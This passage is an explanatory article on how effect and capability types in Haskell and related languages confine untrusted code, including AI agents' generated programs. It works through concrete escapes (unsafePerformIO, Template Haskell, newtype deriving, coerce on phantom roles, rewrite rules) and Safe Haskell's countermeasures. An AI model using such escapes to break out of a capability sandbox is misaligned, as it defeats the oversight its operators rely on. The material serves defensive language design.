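# Escape hatches that void effect and capability guarantees in typed languages

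## What effect and capability types promise, and what can void the promise

A type system sorts the values in a program into kinds, such as numbers, strings and functions, and rejects programs that confuse them. In most languages, a function's type describes only its inputs and outputs. In some languages, the type also records what the function may do when it runs, such as open files or send data over a network. A reader can then learn from the function's type that it doesn't access the disk, without reading its body or the body of anything it calls.

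That helps programmers avoid mistakes, and it matters much more to someone who has to run a stranger's code. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. The agents write small Scala programs instead of calling tools one by one, and the compiler rejects any program whose types show an action the agent has no permission for. But almost every practical language also has features that let code do things its types do not show. How far anyone can rely on the types depends on those features, and on flaws in the language that have the same result.

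### Effects and capabilities

An effect is anything code does besides computing a result, such as reading a file, sending data or changing shared memory. A pure function has no effects, and its result depends only on its arguments. The language Haskell keeps the two kinds of code apart in its types:

```haskell
double :: Int -> Int
double n = n + n

saveNumber :: Int -> IO ()
saveNumber n = writeFile "number.txt" (show n)
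```

In each pair, the first line is the type signature. `double` takes an integer, returns an integer, and can do nothing else. `saveNumber` has an effect type, which states which effects a function may have. Haskell's `IO` is the simplest example: it permits every effect, and a type without it permits none. (The `()` means the action returns no useful value.) An `IO` value only describes an action. Pure code can store it or pass it along, but nothing happens until the main program, which itself has an `IO` type, runs it.

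Purity matters when you rearrange code or reason about it. Choudhury and Krishnaswami (2019), in *Recovering Purity with Comonads and Capabilities*, compare two versions of a function that applies another function to every item of a list, differing only in the order in which they process the items. The versions are interchangeable if the applied function is pure, but if it prints each item, one version prints "left to right" and the other "right to left".

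`IO` is a coarse label, and finer ones exist. *Type, Ability, and Effect Systems* (2025) credits Gifford and Lucassen with introducing effect systems, in papers of 1986 and 1988, as a way to bring operations that read and write memory into functional languages. Gordon (2020), in *Designing with Static Capabilities and Effects*, describes how such a system works. The checker assigns an effect to every primitive action and then works upward, giving each larger expression the least upper bound of the effects of its parts. In a toy system with two effects, where NoHeapWrite ranks below HeapWrite, the rule for doing one thing after another is

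effect(e₁; e₂) = effect(e₁) ⊔ effect(e₂)

so a single write to shared memory anywhere inside an expression marks the whole expression as HeapWrite.

Capabilities approach the same problem from the other side. A capability is a program value that grants access to a resource and that code can only receive, never make up. Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010), in *Joe-E*, present a restricted version of Java built on this idea. One of their examples is a log to which code can only add, slightly shortened below:

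```java
public final class Log {
    private final StringBuilder content = new StringBuilder();
    public void write(String s) { content.append(s); }
}
```

A reference to a `Log` object is a capability to append to that log. Only code that receives the reference can access the log, and that code can add entries but not erase them, because `content` is private. A reviewer can confirm all this by reading only the class.

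Gordon points out that holding a capability shows that code could act, while an effect system checks whether it does. In one C# dialect that Gordon helped design, a thread that only copies one writable reference into another variable changes no shared memory, but the capability rule still forbids running it in parallel with other threads because it holds writable references. The effect system above would allow it. Capability reasoning is less precise here, but it doesn't require inspecting the code. Choudhury and Krishnaswami imagine a function that owns no capabilities and takes a list of output channels and a string. It may print on any channel in the list, so if the list is empty it cannot print, whatever its body contains.

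### A plugin confined to two file operations

Suppose an application loads plugins from third parties, some of them possibly malicious, and wants each plugin to read and write certain files and do nothing else. GHC's *Safe Haskell*, a chapter in the manual of the main Haskell compiler, works through this case, as do Terei, Mazières and colleagues (2012), in *Safe Haskell*, the paper that introduced the feature. The host defines a restricted version of `IO`, named `RIO`:

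```haskell
module RIO (RIO, runRIO, rioReadFile, rioWriteFile) where

newtype RIO a = UnsafeRIO (IO a)

runRIO :: RIO a -> IO a
runRIO (UnsafeRIO action) = action

pathOK :: FilePath -> IO Bool
pathOK path = ...        -- the host's policy goes here

rioReadFile :: FilePath -> RIO String
rioReadFile path = UnsafeRIO $ do
  ok <- pathOK path
  if ok then readFile path else return ""

rioWriteFile :: FilePath -> String -> RIO ()
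rioWriteFile path text = UnsafeRIO $ do
  ok <- pathOK path
  if ok then writeFile path text else return ()

-- plus standard definitions for chaining RIO actions
```

The plugin has to supply one value, `runMe`, of type `RIO ()`:

```haskell
module Danger (runMe) where
import RIO

runMe :: RIO ()
runMe = do
  text <- rioReadFile "notes.txt"
  rioWriteFile "copy.txt" text
```

An `RIO` action is an ordinary `IO` action in a wrapper. The constructor `UnsafeRIO` can wrap any `IO` action, including one that deletes the disk. But the module's first line lists in brackets the names that other modules may use, and `UnsafeRIO` is not among them. A plugin author can therefore use only the two file operations, actions that do nothing, and combinations of these. SPISE MISU, a software company, uses the same pattern for a language-model agent. Its Haskell module *Agent.IO.Restricted* (2026) exports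 an `RIO` type without the constructor, along with a fixed list of operations.

GHC's manual and the 2012 paper both define `runRIO` as a record field, whereas the code above defines it as a plain function. In Haskell, a module that can see a field's name can also replace the field's contents, even if it can't access the constructor, as *Surprises of the Haskell module system (part 2)* (2019) explains. By that rule, a plugin could write `(return ()) { runRIO = anything }` to replace a harmless action with any `IO` action. The language would be working as documented, but the module's author would have exported more than intended.

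With that repaired, the types guarantee that when the host runs `runRIO runMe`, the only input and output the plugin can cause is reading and writing files whose paths `pathOK` approved, plus whatever `pathOK` does to check a path.

The promise is also limited. The plugin can fill an approved file with rubbish. It can also run forever or stop with an error, both of which Terei and colleagues expressly allow even for pure functions. If `pathOK` approves a path it should have refused, the types offer no protection. A plugin of type `IO ()` could delete every file and still pass the compiler's checks, because the compiler has no rule against deleting files. Terei and colleagues left out such rules on purpose. They regard "does not delete files" as a security policy that each application should build for itself, and they want the language to guarantee only that such a policy, once built, will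 hold.

### Four properties behind the promise

The host's confidence rests on four properties of the language and its libraries.

- Type safety: a program that the type checker accepts never treats a value as something it is not. Without it, the plugin could relabel any `IO` action as an `RIO` action, and the host would run it.
- Enforced module boundaries. If a plugin can get at names that a module keeps private, it can apply `UnsafeRIO` itself.
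- Capabilities that code cannot forge. Suppose the host hands the plugin an object that stands for one folder; a plugin that can fabricate the same kind of object for the root folder has the whole disk.
- No ambient authority, which is power that any code can use without being handed a capability. Where a global function opens files for all comers, a plugin that received nothing can still write to the disk.

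The last property needs some care in Haskell, where any module can import the global function `readFile`. This does not hurt the host, because calling `readFile` only yields an `IO` action, which an `RIO` plugin can neither run nor wrap. The danger comes from functions that perform effects behind a pure type, such as `unsafePerformIO`, which runs any `IO` action from inside pure code. The problem is wider in languages without effect types. Choudhury and Krishnaswami note that if a standard library exposes the standard output channel as a global name, every program in the language can print, so the library has to meet the requirement as well as the language. Gordon similarly notes that judging code by the capabilities that enter it is sound in the C# dialect and in Pony, another language with capability types, because both forbid global mutable state.

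The properties also depend on one another. According to Odersky and colleagues, a language can prevent code from forging capabilities only if it has memory safety and strong type safety. For example, a cast that turns a number into a file handle forges a capability.

Mettler and colleagues show how ordinary Java can defeat their log's protections. A native method, written in another language such as C, can do anything to memory. Code can use Java's reflection library to bypass `private`, fetch `content` directly, and change old entries. If someone stores the log in a global variable, every part of the program can append to it. The standard library also lets any code write to any file the program can access, including the file where the log is saved. Most programs do none of these things to their logs, but a reviewer would have to read the entire application to be sure, and the design was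 meant to make reading one short class enough.

### Deliberate and accidental holes

An escape hatch is a documented feature, such as `unsafePerformIO`, that lets a programmer bypass a guarantee of the language. A soundness bug is a flaw in a type system or compiler that lets code break a guarantee without an escape hatch. "Hole" covers both. The difference hardly matters to an attacker. Terei and colleagues, for example, judged one bug in a popular GHC extension to be as bad as `unsafePerformIO`. But it matters a good deal to a defender, because a compiler can reject programs that use a hatch by name, which leaves a safe subset of the language. The compiler can't do this for a bug that nobody has found yet.

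How much a hole matters also depends on whom the guarantee is meant to hold against. *Early Experience with Mesa* (Geschke, Morris and Satterthwaite, 1977) describes a gap in Mesa, a systems language that Xerox built in the 1970s. Mesa has variant records, which can take one of several shapes, and it makes a program test a record's shape before using fields that only that shape has. After the test, however, a procedure call can overwrite the record with a different shape, so the code that follows treats one kind of data as another. The designers knew they could close the gap by copying the record at the moment of the test. They left it open because copying was inefficient and broke useful sharing between data structures, and because the gap had never caused a problem, since programmers hardly ever changed a record's shape after creating it.

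This argument is sensible for code written by colleagues. It doesn't hold for untrusted code, meaning code whose author we don't assume to be careful or well-meaning, because a hostile author would write the overwriting call on purpose.

How much an escape hatch matters also depends on what the guarantee is for. GHC's manual gives two uses for its safe subset, enforcing good style, which it compares to turning on extra compiler warnings, and running untrusted code. For good style, an `unsafePerformIO` that a competent author has placed in a well-tested library does almost no harm. When a host program runs an untrusted plugin, a single call to `unsafePerformIO` in the plugin is enough to void the host's guarantee, and the plugin's author has every reason to make it.

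### Why designers put hatches in

The case for including escape hatches is stronger than it looks, and Geschke and colleagues had made most of it by 1977. Mesa's programmers were writing an operating system, a debugger and a compiler in Mesa itself, about 50,000 lines in all, and they found three reasons to step outside the type system. First, some tasks were impossible inside it, such as turning the compiler's output, which is data, into procedures that could run. Second, the type-safe design sometimes used too much memory. Third, a breach in one place can allow stricter checking everywhere else. For example, programmers occasionally need to do arithmetic on characters. Mesa's designers made characters a separate type rather than treating them as integers, so that the compiler would catch accidental mixing, and let programmers convert explicitly in the few places that needed it.

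Modern reasons for using escape hatches are much the same. A memo cache, for example, stores a function's answers so that it need not compute them again. Writing to the cache changes memory, so the function technically has an effect, but no caller can observe it because the answers are the same as they would be without the cache. A type checker generally cannot establish that. Terei and colleagues mention such functions as a proper use of `unsafePerformIO`, and Odersky and colleagues give the same example for Scala. Similarly, Haskell's `ByteString` library offers what look like pure strings but stores them as packed bytes in raw memory for speed. Escape hatches are also used for calls to the operating system and to libraries in other languages, whose code a Haskell or Scala compiler does not analyze.

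In each case the hatch sits inside a trusted wrapper, a module that uses escape hatches internally and whose author vouches that its interface is safe. Banning the hatches would eliminate `ByteString` as well as the abuses, and it would still leave unchecked code in the system. Geschke and colleagues observe that most languages with strict checking hide such operations in the compiler and run-time system, where ordinary programmers do not have to look at them.

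### From Mesa's LOOPHOLE to Modula-3's UNSAFE

Mesa's designers decided to permit breaches of the type system and make them as visible as possible. Their first device, a wildcard type named `UNSPECIFIED`, worked badly because programmers tended to put it at the interfaces between modules, where it switched off checking in other people's code without their knowledge. The designers came to prefer `RECAST`, an operator that converts a value between any two types of equal size at one marked spot. The same paper describes something close to a capability. A module could give its clients a record with private contents, which they could store and copy but could counterfeit only by violating the type system, as `RECAST` readily allowed.

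By 1979 the operator was called `LOOPHOLE`, and Xerox's researchers were planning a successor system, Cedar, with automatic garbage collection. A garbage collector finds unused memory by following pointers, so one corrupted pointer can crash the whole system. Xerox PARC's *Cedar Mesa Proposal* (1979) therefore sets out a safe subset in which even an incorrect program cannot disturb the collector. Most code was to stay within this subset, but programmers could mark other regions as unchecked and take responsibility for them. According to the proposal, this boundary "limits responsibility, but not vulnerability", because an error in an unchecked region can still corrupt the checked ones.

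Modula-3, which descends from Mesa and Cedar according to the *Modula 3 faq*, turned this into a rule about modules. Modula-3's *Safety*, a page of design rationale, points out that no compiler can check whether the hardware address of a disk controller is correct. A designer who insists on complete safety therefore drives low-level programmers to another language, while one who allows unsafe features everywhere can offer no guarantee. Modula-3 allows a few unsafe features, but only in modules marked `UNSAFE`. A safe module may not import an unsafe interface, but an unsafe module may export a safe one. If every module behind a safe interface is safe, the compiler guarantees that safe code cannot use the interface to corrupt the running program. If any of them is unsafe, the definition of Modula-3 makes the programmer responsible for that guarantee.

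The guarantee depends on whoever wrote the unsafe module. In a team, colleagues can go and ask that person. But a plugin author can also write a module marked `UNSAFE` and give it a safe interface, and under these rules the compiler accepts a host's import of that interface. A host that runs untrusted code therefore has to decide separately which authors to trust, a problem that Safe Haskell's trust rules address.

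## Hidden effects and unchecked casts in Haskell

In ordinary Haskell, someone writing an `RIO` plugin can bypass its restrictions without anyone else's help. The libraries that come with GHC include `unsafePerformIO`, a function of type `IO a -> a`. It takes an action that may do anything and returns the action's result as if it were a plain value. The documentation for its module, *GHC.IO.Unsafe*, on Hackage (the public archive of Haskell packages) describes it as the "back door" into `IO`. With a few more lines of code, a program can also use it to treat any value as a value of any other type.

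### How unsafePerformIO works

A Haskell compiler may evaluate pure expressions in whatever order it likes, yet a program that prints two lines has to print them in the right order. School of Haskell's *Evaluation order and state tokens*, a tutorial, explains how GHC manages both. An `IO` action is a function underneath. It takes a token that stands for the state of the world, and it returns a new token together with its result. With simplified names, the definition is:

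```haskell
newtype IO a = IO (Token -> (Token, a))
```

When a program prints 1 and then 2, GHC passes the first action's output token to the second action as an input, so the compiler cannot move the second action ahead of the first. The main program receives a token when it starts, and GHC discards the last one when the program ends. The tokens exist only during compilation, so they add no run-time overhead.

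`unsafePerformIO` does for a single action what GHC does for the main program. In outline:

```haskell
unsafePerformIO (IO action) =
  case action madeUpToken of
    (_, result) -> result
```

It supplies a token that no earlier action produced and discards the one that comes back. No later action depends on the discarded token, so the action runs only if the program demands `result`. The compiler treats the whole expression as pure.

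How many times the effect happens then depends on lazy evaluation and the optimizer. Haskell computes a value only when something needs it, so if nothing uses the result, the action never runs. GHC may inline a definition, copying its body into the places that use it, and each copy may run the action again. GHC may also merge two identical expressions, so that two intended effects become one. It may also lift an expression out of a function if the expression does not mention the function's argument. The documentation's example is `f x = unsafePerformIO (newIORef [])`, where `newIORef` creates a mutable cell. The programmer presumably wants a new cell for each call, but every call may get the same one. These optimizations are correct for pure code, because a pure expression gives the same answer however often the program computes it. The documentation lists compiler settings that restrict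 each optimization, but adds that they may not be sufficient.

The outline above is too simple even for careful users. School of Haskell's tutorial uses it to define two one-element vectors, writing "A" into one and "B" into the other. Both definitions begin by passing the same made-up token to the same operation, "create a vector of length 1". GHC may merge these identical calls into one, in which case both names refer to the same block of memory and both vectors hold the same letter. This violates a requirement given in a comment in the compiler's source and reproduced in GHC's *Fix mismatch between unsafeDupablePerformIO and note*: the action must run completely or not at all. The `bytestring` library nevertheless offers the simple version for speed, under the name `accursedUnutterablePerformIO`.

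The real definition, in the module's source code on Hackage, has two further protections. One stops two threads from running the same action at once. According to GHC's *add new forms of unsafePerformIO and unsafeInterleaveIO*, it dates from when GHC gained support for multiple processors. The other prevents a deadlock in the memo cache, the standard example of a harmless use. Suppose a function locks its table of stored answers, adds an answer that has not yet been computed, and unlocks the table. If the optimizer determines that the program will certainly need the answer, it may make the program compute it immediately, while the table is still locked. That computation consults the same table, so it waits forever for the lock. GHC's developers fixed this by hiding the result from the part of the optimizer that makes such predictions. So even a well-meant use of `unsafePerformIO` relies on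 compiler details that its author may not know about.

### One clock and two sums

Terei and colleagues show the damage to purity with a clock. Here `usec` is an action that returns the current time in microseconds:

```haskell
usec :: IO Integer

f :: Integer -> Integer
f x = x + unsafePerformIO usec
```

In a pure language, `let x = f 3 in x + x` and `f 3 + f 3` mean the same thing, since the second only replaces a name with its definition. Here the first reads the clock once and doubles the result, so its value is always even. The second may read the clock twice. If the readings are 1,000 and 1,001, it adds 1,003 to 1,004 and gets 2,007.

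The call to `unsafePerformIO` inside `f` does not mention `x`, a pattern the library documentation warns about. GHC may lift the call out of `f`, so that the program reads the clock only once in the entire run. Both sums are then even, and `f` no longer tracks the time. A reader cannot tell any of this from the type `Integer -> Integer`.

### From a hidden effect to an unchecked cast

A function that reads the clock behind a pure type seems a fairly mild offense. The library documentation goes on to a worse one, which it describes as less well known: `unsafePerformIO` is not type safe. The demonstration uses a mutable cell that holds a list:

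```haskell
cell :: IORef [a]
cell = unsafePerformIO (newIORef [])
{-# NOINLINE cell #-}
```

The letter `a` is a type variable, and a definition with this type is polymorphic, meaning that each use may choose its own type for `a`. That is sound for an empty list, which contains nothing and so can serve as a list of numbers or a list of characters. It is not sound for a cell whose contents can change. A program can store `[42]` in `cell`, treating it as a cell for numbers, and then read the same cell as a list of characters. The type checker accepts both uses, and the documentation's version of the program crashes when it tries to print the number as text. (The last line above tells GHC not to inline the definition, because separate copies could create separate cells.)

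The documentation adds that one can use the same trick to write a function of type `a -> b`, which turns any value into a value of any type, but does not spell it out. One way to do so is:

```haskell
cast :: a -> b
cast x = unsafePerformIO $ do
  writeIORef cell [x]
  contents <- readIORef cell
  return (head contents)
```

The second line of the body uses `cell` at type `IORef [a]` and the third uses it at type `IORef [b]`. The code stores a value under one type and reads it back under another, without changing its bits in memory. GHC's libraries also provide this operation as `unsafeCoerce`. Terei and colleagues use it to add a `Float` to an `Int`, which at best gives a wrong number.

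Code that stays within `IO` cannot do this. If a program creates the cell with `cell <- newIORef []`, the cell has one type for the rest of the program, so the compiler rejects code that writes numbers to it and reads characters back. ML-family languages, where any function may have effects, needed a special rule to prevent the same problem. *Allow monomorphism annotations for type variables*, a GHC proposal to give Haskell something similar, describes Standard ML's version, the value restriction, which prevents mutable values from having polymorphic types. Haskell has no such rule and normally doesn't need one. In *Violating memory safety with Haskell's value restriction*, a thread on a Haskell forum, one participant suggests that `IO` is, in a sense, another form of the value restriction. Another points out that GHC's type safety depends on hiding that actions are functions on tokens.

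In Haskell, type safety rests partly on purity. Simon (2003), on a Haskell mailing list, welcomed a proposal to warn programmers that the result of `unsafePerformIO` should always have one fixed type, such as a cell for lists of integers. Following this advice prevents accidental unchecked casts, but a hostile programmer can ignore it.

### Four ways out of RIO

`RIO` confines a plugin only if the plugin can neither run nor wrap an `IO` action. Terei and colleagues list four ways a malicious plugin can get around this in unrestricted Haskell.

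The shortest is `unsafePerformIO` itself:

```haskell
runMe :: RIO ()
runMe = case unsafePerformIO (removeFile "thesis.txt") of
  () -> return ()
```

The last line is an `RIO` action that does nothing. To reach it, the program has to evaluate the expression above it, which deletes the file without running the host's `pathOK` check. This attack breaks purity but leaves type safety and module boundaries intact. Those do not help the host, because the plugin now has ambient authority over everything the process can access. Ordinary GHC still allows this, and a host that searches plugins for `unsafePerformIO` will miss other functions that make it possible. The Haskell 2010 standard includes `unsafeLocalState`, which also has type `IO a -> a`, and the library function `unsafeIOToST` turns an `IO` action into one that pure code may legitimately run.

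A plugin can also import a C function and give it a pure type. This is correct for C's `sin`, which is pure and can be given the type `Double -> Double`. But GHC cannot inspect the C code, so it accepts the same kind of declaration for a function that deletes files. Terei and colleagues regard such an import as equivalent to `unsafePerformIO`. It is also still legal in ordinary Haskell, and it comes from the language standard rather than from GHC. Apart from these imports and `unsafeLocalState`, they consider Haskell 2010 a safe language, so the remaining holes come from what GHC adds to it.

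One of those additions was `Typeable`, a type class. A type class is a set of operations that many types can support, and an instance supplies the operations for one type. A `Typeable` instance supplies a description of the type that a program can examine while it runs. The library's checked conversion function compares the descriptions of two types and, if they match, performs an unchecked cast. The check is therefore only as good as the descriptions, and in 2012 GHC let programmers write their own. A plugin could declare that `RIO` had the same description as `IO`:

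```haskell
instance Typeable1 RIO where
  typeOf1 _ = typeOf1 (return () :: IO ())
```

(`Typeable1` was the variant for types that take one parameter.) After that, the "checked" conversion would turn any `IO` action into an `RIO` action, and the host would run it. This breaks both type safety and the module boundary, since the plugin has made `RIO` values without the hidden constructor. GHC now generates all `Typeable` instances itself and rejects handwritten ones in all code, so this no longer works. GHC's manual therefore no longer lists `Typeable` among the features that safe code may use only in restricted form.

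Template Haskell, the last of the four, is a GHC extension for programs that generate other code during compilation. Such a program can look up a type's definition, including constructors that the type's module does not export. A plugin can look up `RIO`, find `UnsafeRIO`, and generate code that applies it to any `IO` action. The generated code is well typed and pure, so this attack breaks only the module boundary. Ordinary GHC permits it. Template Haskell also runs code on the machine that compiles the program, so a plugin could do harm before the host has started.

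GHC's manual also notes that an unrestricted plugin can import any package on the system, so a flaw in any one of them gives the plugin another way to bypass the effect guarantees.

### A list that should have no small numbers

Unlike `unsafePerformIO`, Generalised Newtype Deriving had no warning in its name, and it was a popular convenience for years. A newtype wraps an existing type. The compiler treats the two as different, but they have the same representation in memory. If a programmer wraps `Int` as `Age`, the operations already written for `Int` would usually work for `Age` too, and this extension lets the programmer request them in one word. GHC used to provide them by reusing the compiled code and giving it a new type.

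Terei and colleagues show how to turn this against a module that protects an invariant. Their module, with some names changed, defines a list with a fixed minimum:

```haskell
module MinList (MinList, insertMinList, newMinList) where

data MinList a = MinList a [a] deriving Show

newMinList :: a -> MinList a
newMinList least = MinList least []

insertMinList :: Ord a => MinList a -> a -> MinList a
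insertMinList old@(MinList least items) new
  | new > least = MinList least (new : items)
  | otherwise   = old
```

The module does not export its constructor, so other code can add items only through `insertMinList`, which ignores any item that is not greater than the minimum. The attacker begins with a newtype that sorts integers backwards:

```haskell
class ToInt t where
  toInt :: f t -> f Int

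instance ToInt Int where
  toInt same = same

newtype Flipped = Flipped Int deriving (Eq, ToInt)

instance Ord Flipped where
  compare (Flipped a) (Flipped b) = compare b a
```

`toInt` converts a container of `t` into a container of `Int`, for any container type `f`. When `t` is `Int`, it returns its argument unchanged. Deriving `ToInt` for `Flipped` makes GHC reuse this code, which gives the attacker a function that turns a `MinList Flipped` into a `MinList Int`. Nobody could have written that function by hand without access to `MinList`'s constructor.

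A program creates a list with the minimum 1 and tries to insert 4, 0, 1, −5, 2 and 3. With ordinary integers, it prints `MinList 1 [3,2,4]`. With `Flipped` integers, the list accepts only 0 and −5, which rank above 1 in the reversed order. After conversion to an ordinary `MinList Int`, the program prints `MinList 1 [-5,0]`, which breaks the module's one rule. The program doesn't crash, because every item is an integer, but any security check that relied on the minimum would now be wrong.

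In combination with another extension, the same feature broke type safety outright. A type family is a function from types to types, which the compiler evaluates, and it can give different answers for a newtype and the type inside it. GHC's *Roles*, a chapter of the compiler's manual, has an example that goes roughly as follows:

```haskell
newtype Age = MkAge Int

type family Answer t
type instance Answer Int = Bool
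type instance Answer Age = Int

class Probe t where
  probe :: t -> Answer t

instance Probe Int where
  probe n = n > 0
```

For `Int`, `probe` returns a `Bool`. If GHC reuses the code for `Age`, it still returns a `Bool`, but its declared result type is now `Int`. *Safe Zero-cost Coercions for Haskell* (Breitner, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to a complete `unsafeCoerce` that GHC 7.6.3 accepted without any unsafe import. A plugin could have used it to relabel an `IO` action as an `RIO` action. A GHC bug report from around 2012, *generalized newtype and type families is unsound*, suggested treating every module that used the extension as unsafe, as a stopgap. The flaw was a soundness bug, since no one had designed the extension to bypass the type checker.

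### What roles fixed and what they left open

GHC 7.8, released in April 2014, repaired the bug with a system of roles. It also introduced a function named `coerce`, which converts between types that have the same representation and costs nothing at run time. GHC accepts a call to `coerce` only if it can establish that the representations match, and each parameter of a type has a role that determines what GHC must establish:

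- A *representational* parameter may change to another type with the same representation. The parameter of an ordinary list has this role, so a list of `Age` can become a list of `Int`.
- A *nominal* parameter may not change at all. GHC assigns this role where the representation might depend on exactly which type it is, as it does when the parameter goes into a type family.
- A *phantom* parameter does not affect the stored data, so it may change to anything.

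For a type T with one parameter of each sort, in the order r, p, n, Breitner and colleagues' rule is

if Coercible r₁ r₂, then Coercible (T r₁ p₁ n) (T r₂ p₂ n)

GHC infers roles from a type's definition. It starts each parameter of a data type at phantom and raises it to representational or nominal when a use requires the stronger role.

Newtype deriving now works by applying `coerce` to the original operation, so the same rules apply. GHC rejects deriving `Probe` for `Age` because it would have to convert a function that returns `Bool` into one that returns `Int`. It also rejects deriving `ToInt` for `Flipped`, which would require changing the parameter of an unknown container `f`. GHC treats that parameter as nominal because the layout of `f` could depend on it. The change broke very little existing code. Of 3,234 Hackage packages that compiled with the previous release, Breitner and colleagues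 found four that failed directly because of the new deriving rules, and in three of them the old code was unsafe.

The type-safety hole is closed, then, but the `MinList` attack has become easier. The attacker can drop the `ToInt` class and write this:

```haskell
badList :: MinList Int
badList = coerce flippedList   -- flippedList :: MinList Flipped
```

GHC accepts the call. `MinList` stores its items in the ordinary way, so GHC infers a representational role for its parameter, and `Flipped` and `Int` have the same representation. The type's definition doesn't record that the module depends on the order of the items. The module's author has to add that information with a role annotation, `type role MinList nominal`, after which GHC rejects the call. Library types such as sets and maps need annotations for the same reason. A map arranges its keys in order, so its key parameter should be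 nominal, while its value parameter can safely stay representational. GHC can't infer this difference because the definition uses both parameters in the same way.

Phantom parameters matter more for capabilities. Suppose a host marks its file handles with a permission, as `File ReadOnly` or `File ReadWrite`, and hides the constructor. If the permission appears only in the type and not in the stored data, GHC infers a phantom role, and a plugin can use `coerce` to turn a `File ReadOnly` into a `File ReadWrite`, forging a capability without any function whose name contains "unsafe". Again, the host's author can prevent this with a one-line role annotation. The `RIO` wrapper doesn't need an annotation to keep out `IO` actions, because GHC lets `coerce` add or remove a newtype's wrapper only where that newtype's constructor is in scope.

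Breitner and colleagues acknowledge that making every type parameter nominal by default would have been sound and would have protected abstractions. They chose the permissive default because it made `coerce` available for more types, kept existing uses of newtype deriving working, and spared most programmers from learning about roles. As a result, a host's safety against an untrusted plugin depends on whether the author of every library type remembered to add an obscure role annotation.

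To restrict `coerce` in untrusted code, Breitner and colleagues considered allowing it only where the constructors of all the types involved are visible, but the check looked too slow and would have forced programmers to import constructors they never used. GHC's *Allow more coercions in Safe Haskell* proposes accepting an author's role annotation as permission instead, on the grounds that someone who wrote one must have thought about the consequences. According to GHC's manual, safe code still cannot use newtype deriving or import the module that provides `coerce`, because programmers may forget nominal annotations.

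## Safe Haskell: the design and its reception

Safe Haskell is a mode of GHC that rejects code containing any of the escape hatches its designers knew about. David Terei and David Mazières of Stanford designed it with Simon Marlow and Simon Peyton Jones of Microsoft Research. It first shipped in GHC 7.2, and their 2012 paper describes the revised form in GHC 7.4. The designers also had to account for libraries such as `ByteString`, which plugins need but which contain escape hatches. They name Modula-3 as an inspiration, a language that lets the author of an unsafe module vouch for its interface. Safe Haskell also lets the person who compiles the program decide whether to trust that author.

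### Guarantees and labels

Terei and colleagues promise that code in the safe language is type safe, that its pure functions have no effects, and that module boundaries are enforced. Each of the four attacks on `RIO` broke at least one of these guarantees.

Safe Haskell also adds two less familiar guarantees. "Modular reasoning" means that adding an import to a module does not change the meaning of code that doesn't use the import. A host needs this guarantee because it must import a plugin to run it, and a plugin that could alter the host's own code could do harm without breaking out of `RIO`. "Semantic consistency" means that an expression that compiles in both the safe language and full Haskell has the same meaning in both.

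All five guarantees depend on the libraries the user chooses to trust. The designers also offer no proof that they closed every loophole, because GHC is too complex for that. They ask GHC's developers to treat any bug that breaks a guarantee as a security bug.

Every module has one of three labels. *Safe* means the compiler has checked that the module follows the rules of the safe language. *Trustworthy* means the module breaks those rules, but its author claims that nobody can misuse its interface. *Unsafe* covers everything else, and safe code cannot import it. Authors put the label at the top of the file, as in `{-# LANGUAGE Safe #-}`. If they leave it out, GHC checks whether the module would compile as Safe and labels it Safe or Unsafe accordingly. GHC never infers Trustworthy, because that label is a promise the author has to make.

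The designers considered labeling individual functions instead, which would have spared library authors from splitting modules that mix safe and unsafe functions. They decided this was too invasive a change to the language. Haskell programmers already tended to put unsafe functions in separate modules, and the extra effort might discourage people from using those functions.

### Banned and restricted features

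The rules have changed since 2012. The table compares those in the paper with those in GHC's current manual.

| Feature | Rule for safe code in 2012 | Rule now | What the feature could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| `unsafePerformIO`, `unsafeCoerce` and similar functions | Safe code cannot import their modules | Same | Purity, type safety |
| Template Haskell | Banned | Banned | Module boundaries |
| Generalised Newtype Deriving | Banned | Banned, with the related `DerivingVia` and the module that provides `coerce` | Module boundaries; in 2012 also type safety |
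| Foreign imports | Must have an `IO` type | Same | Purity |
| Handwritten `Typeable` instances | Banned | GHC rejects them in all code | Type safety, module boundaries |
| Rewrite rules | Banned | GHC drops them | Modular reasoning |
| Overlapping instances | May overlap only instances in the same module | GHC checks each use | Modular reasoning |
| Handwritten `Generic` instances | No rule | Banned | The match between a type and the description of its structure |
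| Annotations | No rule | Banned | Safe Haskell's own restrictions |

A rewrite rule lets GHC's optimizer replace one expression with another, and GHC does not check that the two are equal. A plugin could include a rule that replaces every call to `isPrefixOf`, which tests whether one string begins with another, with `True`. If the host's main module imports the plugin and uses `isPrefixOf` to test whether a path lies in a permitted folder, the optimizer may remove the test. GHC therefore ignores rules defined in Safe modules. It still applies those defined in Trustworthy modules, whose authors have vouched for them.

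Overlapping instances can change the host's code in a similar way. Suppose the host's main module defines an operation for lists of every kind, and the plugin defines a special version for lists of integers:

```haskell
-- in the host's main module
instance Describe [a] where
  describe _ = "some list"

-- in the plugin
instance {-# OVERLAPS #-} Describe [Int] where
  describe _ = "whatever the plugin likes"
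```

GHC normally picks the most specific instance, so importing the plugin would change the result of `describe` for a list of integers in the host. The 2012 rule rejected the plugin's instance. The current rule accepts the instance but rejects the host's call, because the plugin defines neither the class `Describe` nor the list type, and the host has not marked its own instance as overridable. The problem would not arise if the plugin had defined the type itself, because its instance could not then affect code that does not use that type.

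`Generic` instances describe a type's structure so that other code can process it automatically. According to GHC's manual, a handwritten instance is not strictly unsafe, but it could misdescribe the type.

### The trust check

When GHC compiles a Safe module, it also checks that the user trusts every module it imports. For a user U, the check is recursive:

```
trusted(M) =
     M is Safe, and
     trusted(N) for every module N that M imports
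  or
     M is Trustworthy, and
     U trusts the package that contains M, and
     trusted(N) for every module N that M imports with "import safe"
```

Haskell authors distribute their modules in packages. Users record which packages they trust in a database on their own machine, or name them on the command line. A Trustworthy module's author also vouches for any module it brings in with a plain `import`. If the author writes `import safe` instead, the guarantee holds only if the user trusts the imported module independently.

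Terei and colleagues illustrate the check with two packages, Wuggle and P, each containing one module:

| Package | Module | Label | Plain imports | Safe imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuggle | Buggle | Safe | `Prelude` (treated as a safe import, like every import in a Safe module) | None marked |
| P | M | Trustworthy | `System.IO.Unsafe` | Buggle |

P's author therefore answers for M's use of `System.IO.Unsafe`, but not for Buggle.

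Suppose the user trusts P and `base`, the package that contains Haskell's standard library, and wants to know whether M is trusted.

1. M is Trustworthy and the user trusts P, so GHC moves on to M's safe imports. It does not check `System.IO.Unsafe`, which M imports in the ordinary way.
2. M's only safe import is Buggle. Buggle is Safe, so GHC has to check everything Buggle imports, which is just `Prelude`.
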